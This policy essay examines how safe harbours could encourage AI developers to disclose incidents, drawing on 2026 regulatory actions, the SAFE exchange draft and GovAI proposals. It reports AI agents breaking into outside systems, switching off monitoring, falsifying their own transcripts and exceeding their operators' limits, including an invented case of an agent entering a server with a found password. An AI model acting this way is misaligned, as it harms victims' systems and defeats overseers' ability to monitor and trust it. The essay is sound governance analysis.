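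On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later it sent legal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered past safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, and the agency planned to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The investigation had reportedly been running for months, so the disclosures may not have started it, but the FTC learned from them which incidents to ask about.

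Anthropic told federal officials about the visa applications on Thursday 8 October. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI that President Trump had created five days earlier, declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents" and repair any harm. It also threatened consequences, which *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes as unspecified. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Two days later its chairman, Jay Clayton, cited the visa case as a reason to consider compulsory reporting (MeriTalk).

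In practice, the demand for immediate disclosure was a warning with no defined penalty, and Anthropic, the company criticised, had just come forward. The criticism had some basis, because Anthropic had been slow. But another developer with an old, harmless incident in its records could conclude that it would be publicly rebuked if it reported the incident late and would face no consequences if it kept quiet.

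Federal agencies were more constructive. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents in training and testing. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that defeat the limits its operator has set, even if no one outside the company is harmed. The visa applications would probably qualify, although SB 53 did not cover them. The guidance also covers near misses and recommends that developers keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did and find the root cause.

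Such thorough records set out what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that these details could help an engineer at another company prevent a similar incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could also use them as evidence.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI draws partly on the company's own disclosures. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, alleging that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled the public about it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had told Bonta's office it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta then described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents".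 The complaint also cites OpenAI's announcement in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major laboratory had found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

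California seeks fines of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, which are small for a company of OpenAI's size. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both of the named OpenAI organisations, the total would be $400,000. A different way of counting could produce a much larger figure, but OpenAI probably has more to fear from the state's other demands, which are the surrender of profits and an order to change how it tests its models. The case also doesn't depend on whether OpenAI reported its incidents on time, so waiving a penalty for late reporting, as the ICC did in Sri Lanka, would not have affected it.

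At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR told legislators that outside auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they would be invited back. METR received Anthropic's transcripts and examined the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI, so his warning applies to some of the outside scrutiny that the public record relies on.

The companies gained mostly goodwill from the organisations they dealt with. Hugging Face thanked OpenAI for its cooperation, and Irregular praised Anthropic's transparency while continuing its own investigation. OpenAI also told the supplier about the software flaw its agents had exploited, which helps everyone who uses the product. No authority appears to have offered either company leniency in return. Courts and regulators may still give credit for cooperation when these cases end, as American prosecutors did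 for Siemens, but neither company could count on that when it disclosed.

### Did penalties discourage disclosure, or did scrutiny produce it?

Disclosure without leniency is unattractive, as the comparison of costs in the first section shows. Suppose a laboratory faces a $10 million penalty for an incident. Lawsuits and lost business would cost it another $20 million if it disclosed the incident, or $50 million if someone else exposed it. The total is $30 million for disclosure and $60 million for exposure, so the laboratory should disclose only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 50 percent. Waiving the whole penalty for a laboratory that discloses would lower that threshold to 33 percent. Lawsuits and lost business make up most of the cost whether the laboratory discloses or is exposed.

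One reading of 2026 is that the penalties will discourage future reports. Arnold and Llerena observe that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. The FTC sent its first demands to two companies that had published incidents, and California based its most quotable accusation on OpenAI's own count. A lawyer advising another laboratory would have good reason to recommend saying as little as possible.

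The companies may instead have disclosed because outsiders were watching. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI did. Anthropic began searching in response to OpenAI's announcement, and found its fourth break-in while preparing records for METR. By mid-September, outside researchers had identified further incidents that they linked to OpenAI's agents. If so, the laboratories behaved like the Counter-Strike coaches, who confessed once they knew someone was reviewing the recordings.

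The timing favours the second reading so far. OpenAI announced the monitoring failures in early October and Anthropic published its report on 9 October, both after the FTC confirmed its investigation on 30 September. If penalties had a strong and immediate effect, disclosures should have fallen after that confirmation. Both companies had also known since the summer that attorneys general and private plaintiffs were interested in them. But this test covers only a few weeks, and California's lawsuit, the most serious consequence yet, came too late to have affected any of these decisions.

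The Philadelphia tip is the hardest disclosure to explain by fear alone. It sat in a spam folder, and the police might never have connected it with Anthropic. The company may have expected investigators to find it eventually, since the FTC was already asking questions and METR had seen other transcripts. It may also have wanted a clean record before selling shares to the public, or thought that the police ought to know. The public record doesn't show which of these motives led Anthropic to disclose it.

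Both readings could be right about different incidents. If a victim can detect the damage, the developer risks exposure, and heavy penalties for concealment make disclosure more attractive. The same penalties mainly give the developer a reason to keep its records private when those records hold the only evidence. California's lawsuit covers both kinds of incident. It seeks to penalise OpenAI for an attack that Hugging Face discovered, and it uses figures that the state may not have been able to obtain without OpenAI's help.

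Those figures are also rare evidence of how much a company had not published. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents of lost control by the time of the lawsuit, compared with the more than 80 it had described to investigators. If so, OpenAI had made public at most about a third of them. Many of the rest may have been trivial, and the count doesn't mean that 80 attacks succeeded. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports Bonta's complaint that the company had not given detailed information on dozens of the incidents.

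The 80 incidents are only those OpenAI found and chose to tell the state about. Incidents that a developer never looks for don't appear in any count. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic's search eventually covered 481 million transcripts, from which software picked out 9.2 million for closer examination, and identified four break-ins. A company that never ran such a search could truthfully say that it knew of no incidents. SB 53 does little to discourage this, because a developer that assesses the risks of its internal models less thoroughly has less to tell the state.

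## How a safe harbour for AI incident disclosure could be built

An AI developer that searches its own records more thoroughly finds more incidents, but it also creates more evidence for lawsuits. In the second half of 2026, three groups proposed ways to get such incidents disclosed despite this risk. An alliance of technology companies drafted rules for a confidential exchange. GovAI, a research organisation, recommended wider reporting duties and trial safe harbours, and a White House task force urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cyberattacks.

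### An industry exchange without legal protection

On 4 August the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). All five companies belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations.

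Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* sets out the draft terms. Members would report an incident if an AI system entered or exploited someone else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also report certain near misses. A member would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days. The member would normally publish a preliminary account within 30 days and report on its repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive adds a 72-hour limit for warning customers about a credible exposure of their data.

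SAFE is modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system. Pilots report to NASA because the FAA has promised to waive penalties for those who do, but SAFE offers no such promise from anyone. A member would send its disclosure to a body that includes competitors and customers, publish an account a month later, and remain open to every lawsuit and investigation it faced before. SAFE therefore reduces neither the penalty nor the collateral consequences discussed in the first section.

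The aviation comparison is also a little confused. The Linux Foundation describes NASA's system as one for flight accidents, but NASA passes accident reports to the authorities with names attached. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software surrounding an agent, which can see everything the agent does, is like a flight recorder. But flight recorders are for accident investigators, while NASA's system relies on short accounts from which analysts remove identifying details. A full recording of an agent's actions would identify the laboratory almost immediately.

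The alliance is relying on cybersecurity specialists' existing habit of sharing, and Nvidia's Julien Soriano reported "very little pushback". That habit is a weak guide to whether developers will report their own incidents, because a company that warns others about a hacker is usually the victim, while a developer that reports its own agent admits that it caused the damage. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers behind the best-known incidents of 2026, were not members of the alliance when the draft appeared.

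### GovAI's mix of duties and protection

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published on 18 September, relies mainly on legal duties. California officials had said that the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for compulsory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation, and developers do not have to tell each other what they learn.

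In its brief, GovAI recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents in training, testing and internal use. Sufficiently serious cases would get an independent investigation. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and outsiders would need more reliable ways to identify whose AI agent took an action. Developers would also have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they completed the repairs and shared the lessons. GovAI also recommends piloting safe harbours alongside these duties to encourage early and candid reports.

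The proposals on evidence may do more for disclosure than the safe harbours would. If the victim of an attack can trace an agent to its developer, the developer has to expect exposure, which makes a waiver worth having. A waiver without those evidence measures would resemble cycling's reduced bans, which no rider came forward to claim before being caught. GovAI also seems right to ask only for pilots, since nobody has tried such a safe harbour for AI developers.

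### Whom the White House relief covers

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force met on 12 November, and reports of what it decided conflict. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg and an unnamed official, reported that the force had decided agencies should limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, perhaps longer, to encourage AI companies to report serious ones. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, instead described relief for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed.

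Geller's version has better support. The statement he quotes is about organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which describes victims of attacks. A Reuters report carried by CNA also treats AI developers and victims separately. The task force heard about progress on standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, and it discussed how critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Even the official in Bloomberg's report argued that agencies' old standards for responding to cyber incidents might be out of date, which is a better reason to protect a hacked bank from legal consequences than to protect the laboratory whose AI agent hacked it.

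The relief therefore appears to cover companies attacked by AI. A laboratory could presumably use it if outsiders broke into its network, but not if its AI agent broke into someone else's. This reading also fits what Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, had said in October about AI products that hack websites: "If your product does that, you are responsible" (quoted by MeriTalk).

Even companies that had been attacked got only a recommendation, so each agency can decide what to do. The recommendation does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and California sued OpenAI four days after the meeting. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump* (2026) reports that the government's statement left open whether companies would report voluntarily and whether the relief would replace or extend existing federal protection.

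Developers may still get some form of safe harbour. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief and the task force's vice-chair, is responsible for drafting protocols for laboratories to report cyber incidents to the government. Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı* dates the start of the task force's 120-day study to 15 October, so its report would be due in mid-February 2027.

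### The federal law on sharing cyber threats

The existing protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In mid-November 2026 the Act was still in force, but only until 11 December, under a stopgap budget measure (Defense One, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). It had lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November that year until 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires*, 2025). President Trump signed a further renewal on 3 February, which Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes as retroactive to the original lapse.

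The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits and regulatory penalties for voluntarily sharing information about cyber threats with the government. The public also cannot obtain the information through freedom of information requests, and a company that shares it does not give up legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.

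These protections cover only the sharing of information. A laboratory might be able to send the government technical details of an attack by its AI agent without being liable for sending them, but the victim could still sue over the attack itself. An AI safe harbour could copy the Act's rules on confidentiality and privilege, but it would have to add a provision covering the incident itself.

The safe harbour should also avoid the Act's short renewals. A laboratory that discovers a break-in in early December may send a first report under the Act and have its full findings ready in January, when the protection may no longer exist. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State called such renewals "counterproductive" in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026). An expiry date does less damage if the law keeps protecting any matter that a company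 first reported before that date.

### Laboratories, participants and whistleblowers

Three groups need protection for different reasons. A laboratory that reports an incident risks fines and lawsuits. A whistleblower who reports the laboratory risks retaliation. An employee who reports his own part in an incident risks retaliation and a penalty for what he did, and his employer may have a lawful reason to dismiss him.

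| | Laboratory that reports | Employee who reports his own part | Whistleblower |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Exempts incident reports from public records requests, but waives no penalty | No waiver | Bans retaliation against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US Senate bill of 2025 | Nothing | No waiver | Would ban retaliation for reporting breaches of federal law or serious dangers from AI |
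| EU law and its code of practice | The code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing | Liability for the original act remains | Bans retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act |

The laws give the middle group some protection. An engineer who took part in an incident can also be a whistleblower, in which case a ban on retaliation covers her report. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for safety staff. Under the EU's whistleblower directive, a person who follows its rules is not liable for the disclosure itself. But the directive leaves other liability in place, so an employer could still discipline an engineer for falsifying a record.

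None of the three proposals appears to fill this gap. SAFE sets obligations for its members, GovAI's recommendations mostly concern developers, and the White House relief is for companies. The Justice Department's pilot for individuals does not help either, because unauthorised computer access is not among the six kinds of crime it covers.

The department may have an opportunity to add it. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the department announced its own task force on AI in November, and that its duties include writing guidance on prosecuting AI-related offences and judging companies' compliance measures. That guidance could set terms for a participant who comes forward. For now, the best an engineer can hope for is a promise from her employer, like the one Siemens made, which would not bind prosecutors.

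### Terms for an AI safe harbour

**Covered acts.** SB 53's definition is too narrow for a safe harbour because it leaves out most of the incidents of 2026. SAFE's list and the federal guidance's definition of a control incident are closer to what is needed. A safe harbour should cover events of these kinds during training, testing and internal use, whether or not anyone was harmed.

The scheme also needs a list of the human failures it forgives. The ICC waived only the charge for failing to report. An AI regulator could start with the same waiver, but it would achieve little while most incidents carry no duty to report. The scheme would also have to cover regulators' penalties for inadvertent mistakes, such as connecting a test environment to the internet.

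**Recipient.** A body that can punish disclosers is a poor choice to receive their reports. The White House task force is unsuitable because its members include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, which is investigating the laboratories. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would be better suited to the role NASA plays in aviation reporting, since it writes standards and cannot fine anyone. The FTC would then promise not to ask it for disclosers' names, as the FAA did with NASA. SAFE would let government agencies take part as observers with no control, and its final rules should keep enforcement agencies from seeing reports that identify a member.

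If an agent discovers an unknown software flaw, its developer can report it to Gold Eagle, a voluntary federal clearinghouse for weaknesses that AI discovers. That would help the software's users, but Gold Eagle is not meant for finding out why the agent attacked anyone. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to consider how the new schemes handle liability and confidentiality.

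A laboratory can report within four business days that an incident happened, but it can rarely explain the incident that quickly. A marker, borrowed from cartel leniency, would solve this by letting the laboratory secure its protection with a short notice and complete the report later. The four days should begin when somebody responsible for handling incidents learns of it. The EPA starts its 21 days when any employee has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The same rule would punish an AI laboratory for not reporting an incident that its managers knew nothing about.

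Old incidents need a separate disclosure window, because laboratories hold years of test records that few people have read. Opening the window when a new reporting duty takes effect would follow Beer and de Mooij's advice to tie an amnesty to a one-time change.

**Evidence.** SAFE's draft would have members keep the prompts, records of the agent's steps and use of software tools, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. Developers should store these where the agent cannot alter them, since some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own transcripts. They also need to keep them long enough to check later disclosures. If a laboratory deletes its logs after 30 days, nobody can use them to check an engineer's account of what happened three months ago.

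The SAFE draft makes an incident reportable regardless of intent, even if the people running the test believed the environment was simulated. This is a good rule for deciding what to report, but legal protection should depend on intent. A manager who knowingly sent an agent to attack a live company should get no protection.

Concealment is harder to exclude, because most of the employees who need the scheme will have hidden something. The FAA faced this problem in 2010 with pilots who had lied about taking antidepressants, and for six months it forgave those who came forward. An AI scheme could likewise forgive omissions made before it was announced, but refuse protection to anyone who lies in the disclosure itself or destroys evidence once an investigation has begun.

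Protection should depend on fixing the fault because, as Innes argued, an undisclosed fault keeps doing damage. SAFE asks for an update within 90 days, and the EPA normally requires correction within 60. A fixed period suits a leaking pipe better than a model that behaves badly for reasons nobody understands. The laboratory could therefore contain the problem first, for example by cutting off the agent's internet access, and take longer to deal with the cause. GovAI's proposal for follow-up matters here because one of Anthropic's models filed most of its visa applications after the company had disclosed similar failures.

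**Victims' claims.** A regulator should not forgive what a discloser owes to someone else, so a company hacked by an AI agent must keep its right to compensation. But the law could limit how much the discloser pays. Under American cartel law, a leniency recipient that cooperates with its victims already pays only their actual loss instead of three times as much. An AI law could rule out punitive damages for a laboratory that promptly warned the victim and helped it recover.

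In the previous section's example, waiving the laboratory's $10 million penalty lowered the chance of exposure at which disclosure pays from 50 percent to 33 percent. Lawsuits and lost business would still cost the laboratory $20 million after disclosure. If a limit on damages halved that cost, the threshold would fall to about 17 percent, and the limit would save the laboratory as much as the waiver.

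SAFE's plan for a public account within 30 days would undo much of the confidentiality it promises, at least if the account names the member. Victims need to know whose agent was involved, but other developers mainly need to know which control failed. SAFE could inform developers by publishing tests, detection rules and recommended settings, as the draft also proposes. It could name the member later, or only in serious cases.

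### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an American laboratory runs overnight tests of an AI agent. On 1 September, the agent uses a password it found online to enter a small software company's server, copies two files and stops. The engineer cuts the connection. Because a release is close, she leaves the access out of the incident log and records the run as a network failure. The software company notices nothing. The fault that let the agent out remains in a template that other teams use. On 1 December, she considers telling someone.

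Suppose she would be dismissed if she disclosed the omission, and would lose $150,000 in pay and unvested shares. If someone else discovered it, she would also lose her reputation for honesty, which would bring her total loss to $250,000. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that someone else would discover it.

| Rule | The engineer | The laboratory | The software company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | Can lose her job | Probably has no duty to report, and gets no waiver if it does | Learns only if somebody chooses to tell it |
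| Aviation-style | Is too late for a waiver, but can still report in confidence | May receive an anonymous warning about the template | May never learn |
| First-to-report leniency | Escapes official penalties if she reports first | Loses its own chance once she has reported | Learns, and can claim compensation |
| EPA-style | Gets nothing | Missed its deadline on 22 September | Learns if the laboratory reports anyway |

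Under present rules, silence has an expected cost of $50,000, a third of the cost of disclosure. Speaking up would make sense only if she put the chance of discovery above 60 percent. SB 53 probably does not require a report, because nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive its developer. Its ban on retaliation may not help her either, because a single minor break-in is unlikely to count as a catastrophic danger. California's general whistleblower law might protect her report if she reasonably believed the access was illegal, but her employer could say it was dismissing her for the false entry.

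An aviation-style rule would have worked better on the night of the incident. She could have spent half an hour on a report and received proof of it. If her employer had also agreed not to punish her, she would have had no reason to falsify the log. By December she no longer qualifies for protection, because the 10-day limit has passed and the omission was deliberate. She can still report, and analysts could warn other laboratories about the fault. But they might not be able to tell the software company without revealing which laboratory was involved, which could identify her because only a few people know about the incident.

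The incentive created by first-to-report leniency depends on whether anyone else might report. If a colleague also saw the alert and has a 30 percent chance of reporting it, the overall chance of discovery rises from 20 to 44 percent, and staying silent has an expected cost of $110,000. That is still less than the $150,000 she would lose by being dismissed, so the risk that her colleague reports first is not enough to make her disclose. If the rule also barred her employer from dismissing her, disclosure might cost only $40,000 in legal fees and lost goodwill, and she would be better off reporting even if no colleague knew.

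The EPA-style rule gives the worst result. The laboratory's 21 days began when she discovered the incident and ended before any manager heard of it. If she tells her manager in December, it will be too late for the laboratory to get the standard discount, and he will have good reason to blame her for that.

A scheme for this case would combine parts of several rules. The laboratory would promise not to dismiss her or take her shares over an omission she disclosed during a fixed window. The laboratory's own reporting period would start when she told her manager, so a four-day rule would give it until 7 December to send a first notice. It would then warn the software company, repair the template and keep its protection from regulatory action. With the cost of coming forward reduced to $40,000, she should do so if she puts the chance of discovery above 16 percent. She would still risk prosecution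 if she had changed the log to mislead investigators, because neither the laboratory nor a safety agency could promise her immunity from criminal charges.

### Would it excuse negligence?

A safe harbour could let a developer test dangerous agents carelessly and avoid penalties by reporting the results. This objection is stronger for AI than for aviation, because a careless pilot risks his own life, while a laboratory mostly risks other people's computers. A large laboratory might treat reporting as a cheap alternative to building a secure test environment.

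Preserving victims' claims partly addresses this, since the laboratory would still pay for the damage. Recovering the profit from a violation, as the EPA does, addresses another part. A developer that saved $2 million by skipping proper isolation should pay that sum even if the regulator waives the rest of the penalty. Gross negligence should stay outside the scheme, as it does in the airlines' own reporting programmes.

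The EPA denies relief for repeat violations. The same rule for AI would discourage a laboratory from reporting that its first repair had failed, which other developers need to know. It would be better to withhold protection only if the laboratory had not made the repair it promised, so that a laboratory whose honest repair did not work would still qualify.

### Few laboratories and valuable secrets

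NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are many thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so specialists could often guess which company an alert described. A manager inside that company would find it even easier to guess who wrote the report.

Broad membership only partly hides where a report came from. SAFE invites reports from cloud providers, infrastructure operators and independent researchers, so a report about a common tool might have come from many places. But an account of an unreleased model escaping from a test points to one of the few developers that have such models. Delaying publication and grouping similar cases would make the source harder to guess, but would also delay warnings.

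A scheme for AI should therefore depend more on promises than on anonymity. The airlines' programmes are a better guide here than NASA's system, because employers and the FAA read the airline reports and have agreed not to punish people for them. An AI laboratory could form a similar committee with a regulator and a representative chosen by its staff. If the staff had no union, the laboratory would have to make sure that managers could not remove their representative.

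A small industry will also pay more per report. If a reporting system for AI incidents cost about $3 million a year, as NASA's aviation and railway systems each do, and received 300 reports, each report would cost $10,000. That seems affordable for companies of this size, but the body receiving the reports would find it harder to criticise the companies if it depended on their fees.

Laboratories are also protective of their secrets because they have so few competitors. Prompts and records of an agent's steps can reveal how a company trains and tests its models. They may also contain working methods of attack, so a leak could help attackers as well as harm the company commercially. A laboratory might reasonably refuse to send such material to an exchange that other technology companies helped to design, even one with the independent governance that SAFE promises.

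Trade secrecy justifies limiting who sees the evidence, but not withholding the report. The laboratory could keep the full record under seal and send the recipient a summary, with outside investigators entitled to inspect the original. Other developers would receive only what they need to learn from the incident, such as the kind of connection through which a test environment leaked, and not the model's instructions.

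### Why not simply require reports?

Clayton has suggested that developers may have to report incidents, and GovAI wants the duty to include near misses. If the law can require reports, rewarding them looks unnecessary. A reporting duty also treats laboratories equally, whereas a voluntary scheme exposes those that report candidly to more scrutiny than their competitors.

This argument is right for serious incidents. A laboratory whose agent breaks into a hospital's computer systems should have to report it. But a duty to report works only if someone knows about the event and recognises it as reportable. It would not have prompted Anthropic to search its old transcripts, and the invented engineer's laboratory would have complied fully without knowing about the incident. A heavy penalty for late reports could also discourage a company from looking for past incidents.

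Identifying a near miss takes more judgement. The law can reasonably require a report when an agent contacts an outside server, because a computer can record that. Whether an agent that hesitated over a stolen password "nearly" used it is a matter of opinion, and the engineer who watched it is best placed to judge. At Reagan National Airport, pilots voluntarily reported close calls with helicopters about twice as often as controllers did under compulsory reporting. This does not show that voluntary reporting works better, because the reports came from different groups of people, but either set of reports alone would have missed many close calls.

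A safe harbour could combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. Above a stated threshold of severity, a laboratory would have to report an incident to the regulator and could earn a reduced penalty by cooperating. Below it, reports would be voluntary and confidential, and regulators could not base a penalty on them. Laboratories would be tempted to describe serious incidents as minor, so outside auditors could compare a random sample of the voluntary reports with the original logs. A laboratory would lose its protection if it had disguised an incident, but not if it had misjudged one honestly and corrected the report promptly.

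Lawmakers would also have to avoid copying a condition in the Justice Department's policy for companies, which gives no credit for disclosing something that a company already had a duty to report. Under that condition, every extension of the duty to report would shrink the safe harbour, and extending it to near misses, as GovAI proposes, would remove protection from the reports that most need candour. The duty could cover only the fact that an incident happened, while the safe harbour protected the fuller explanation of who made which mistake.
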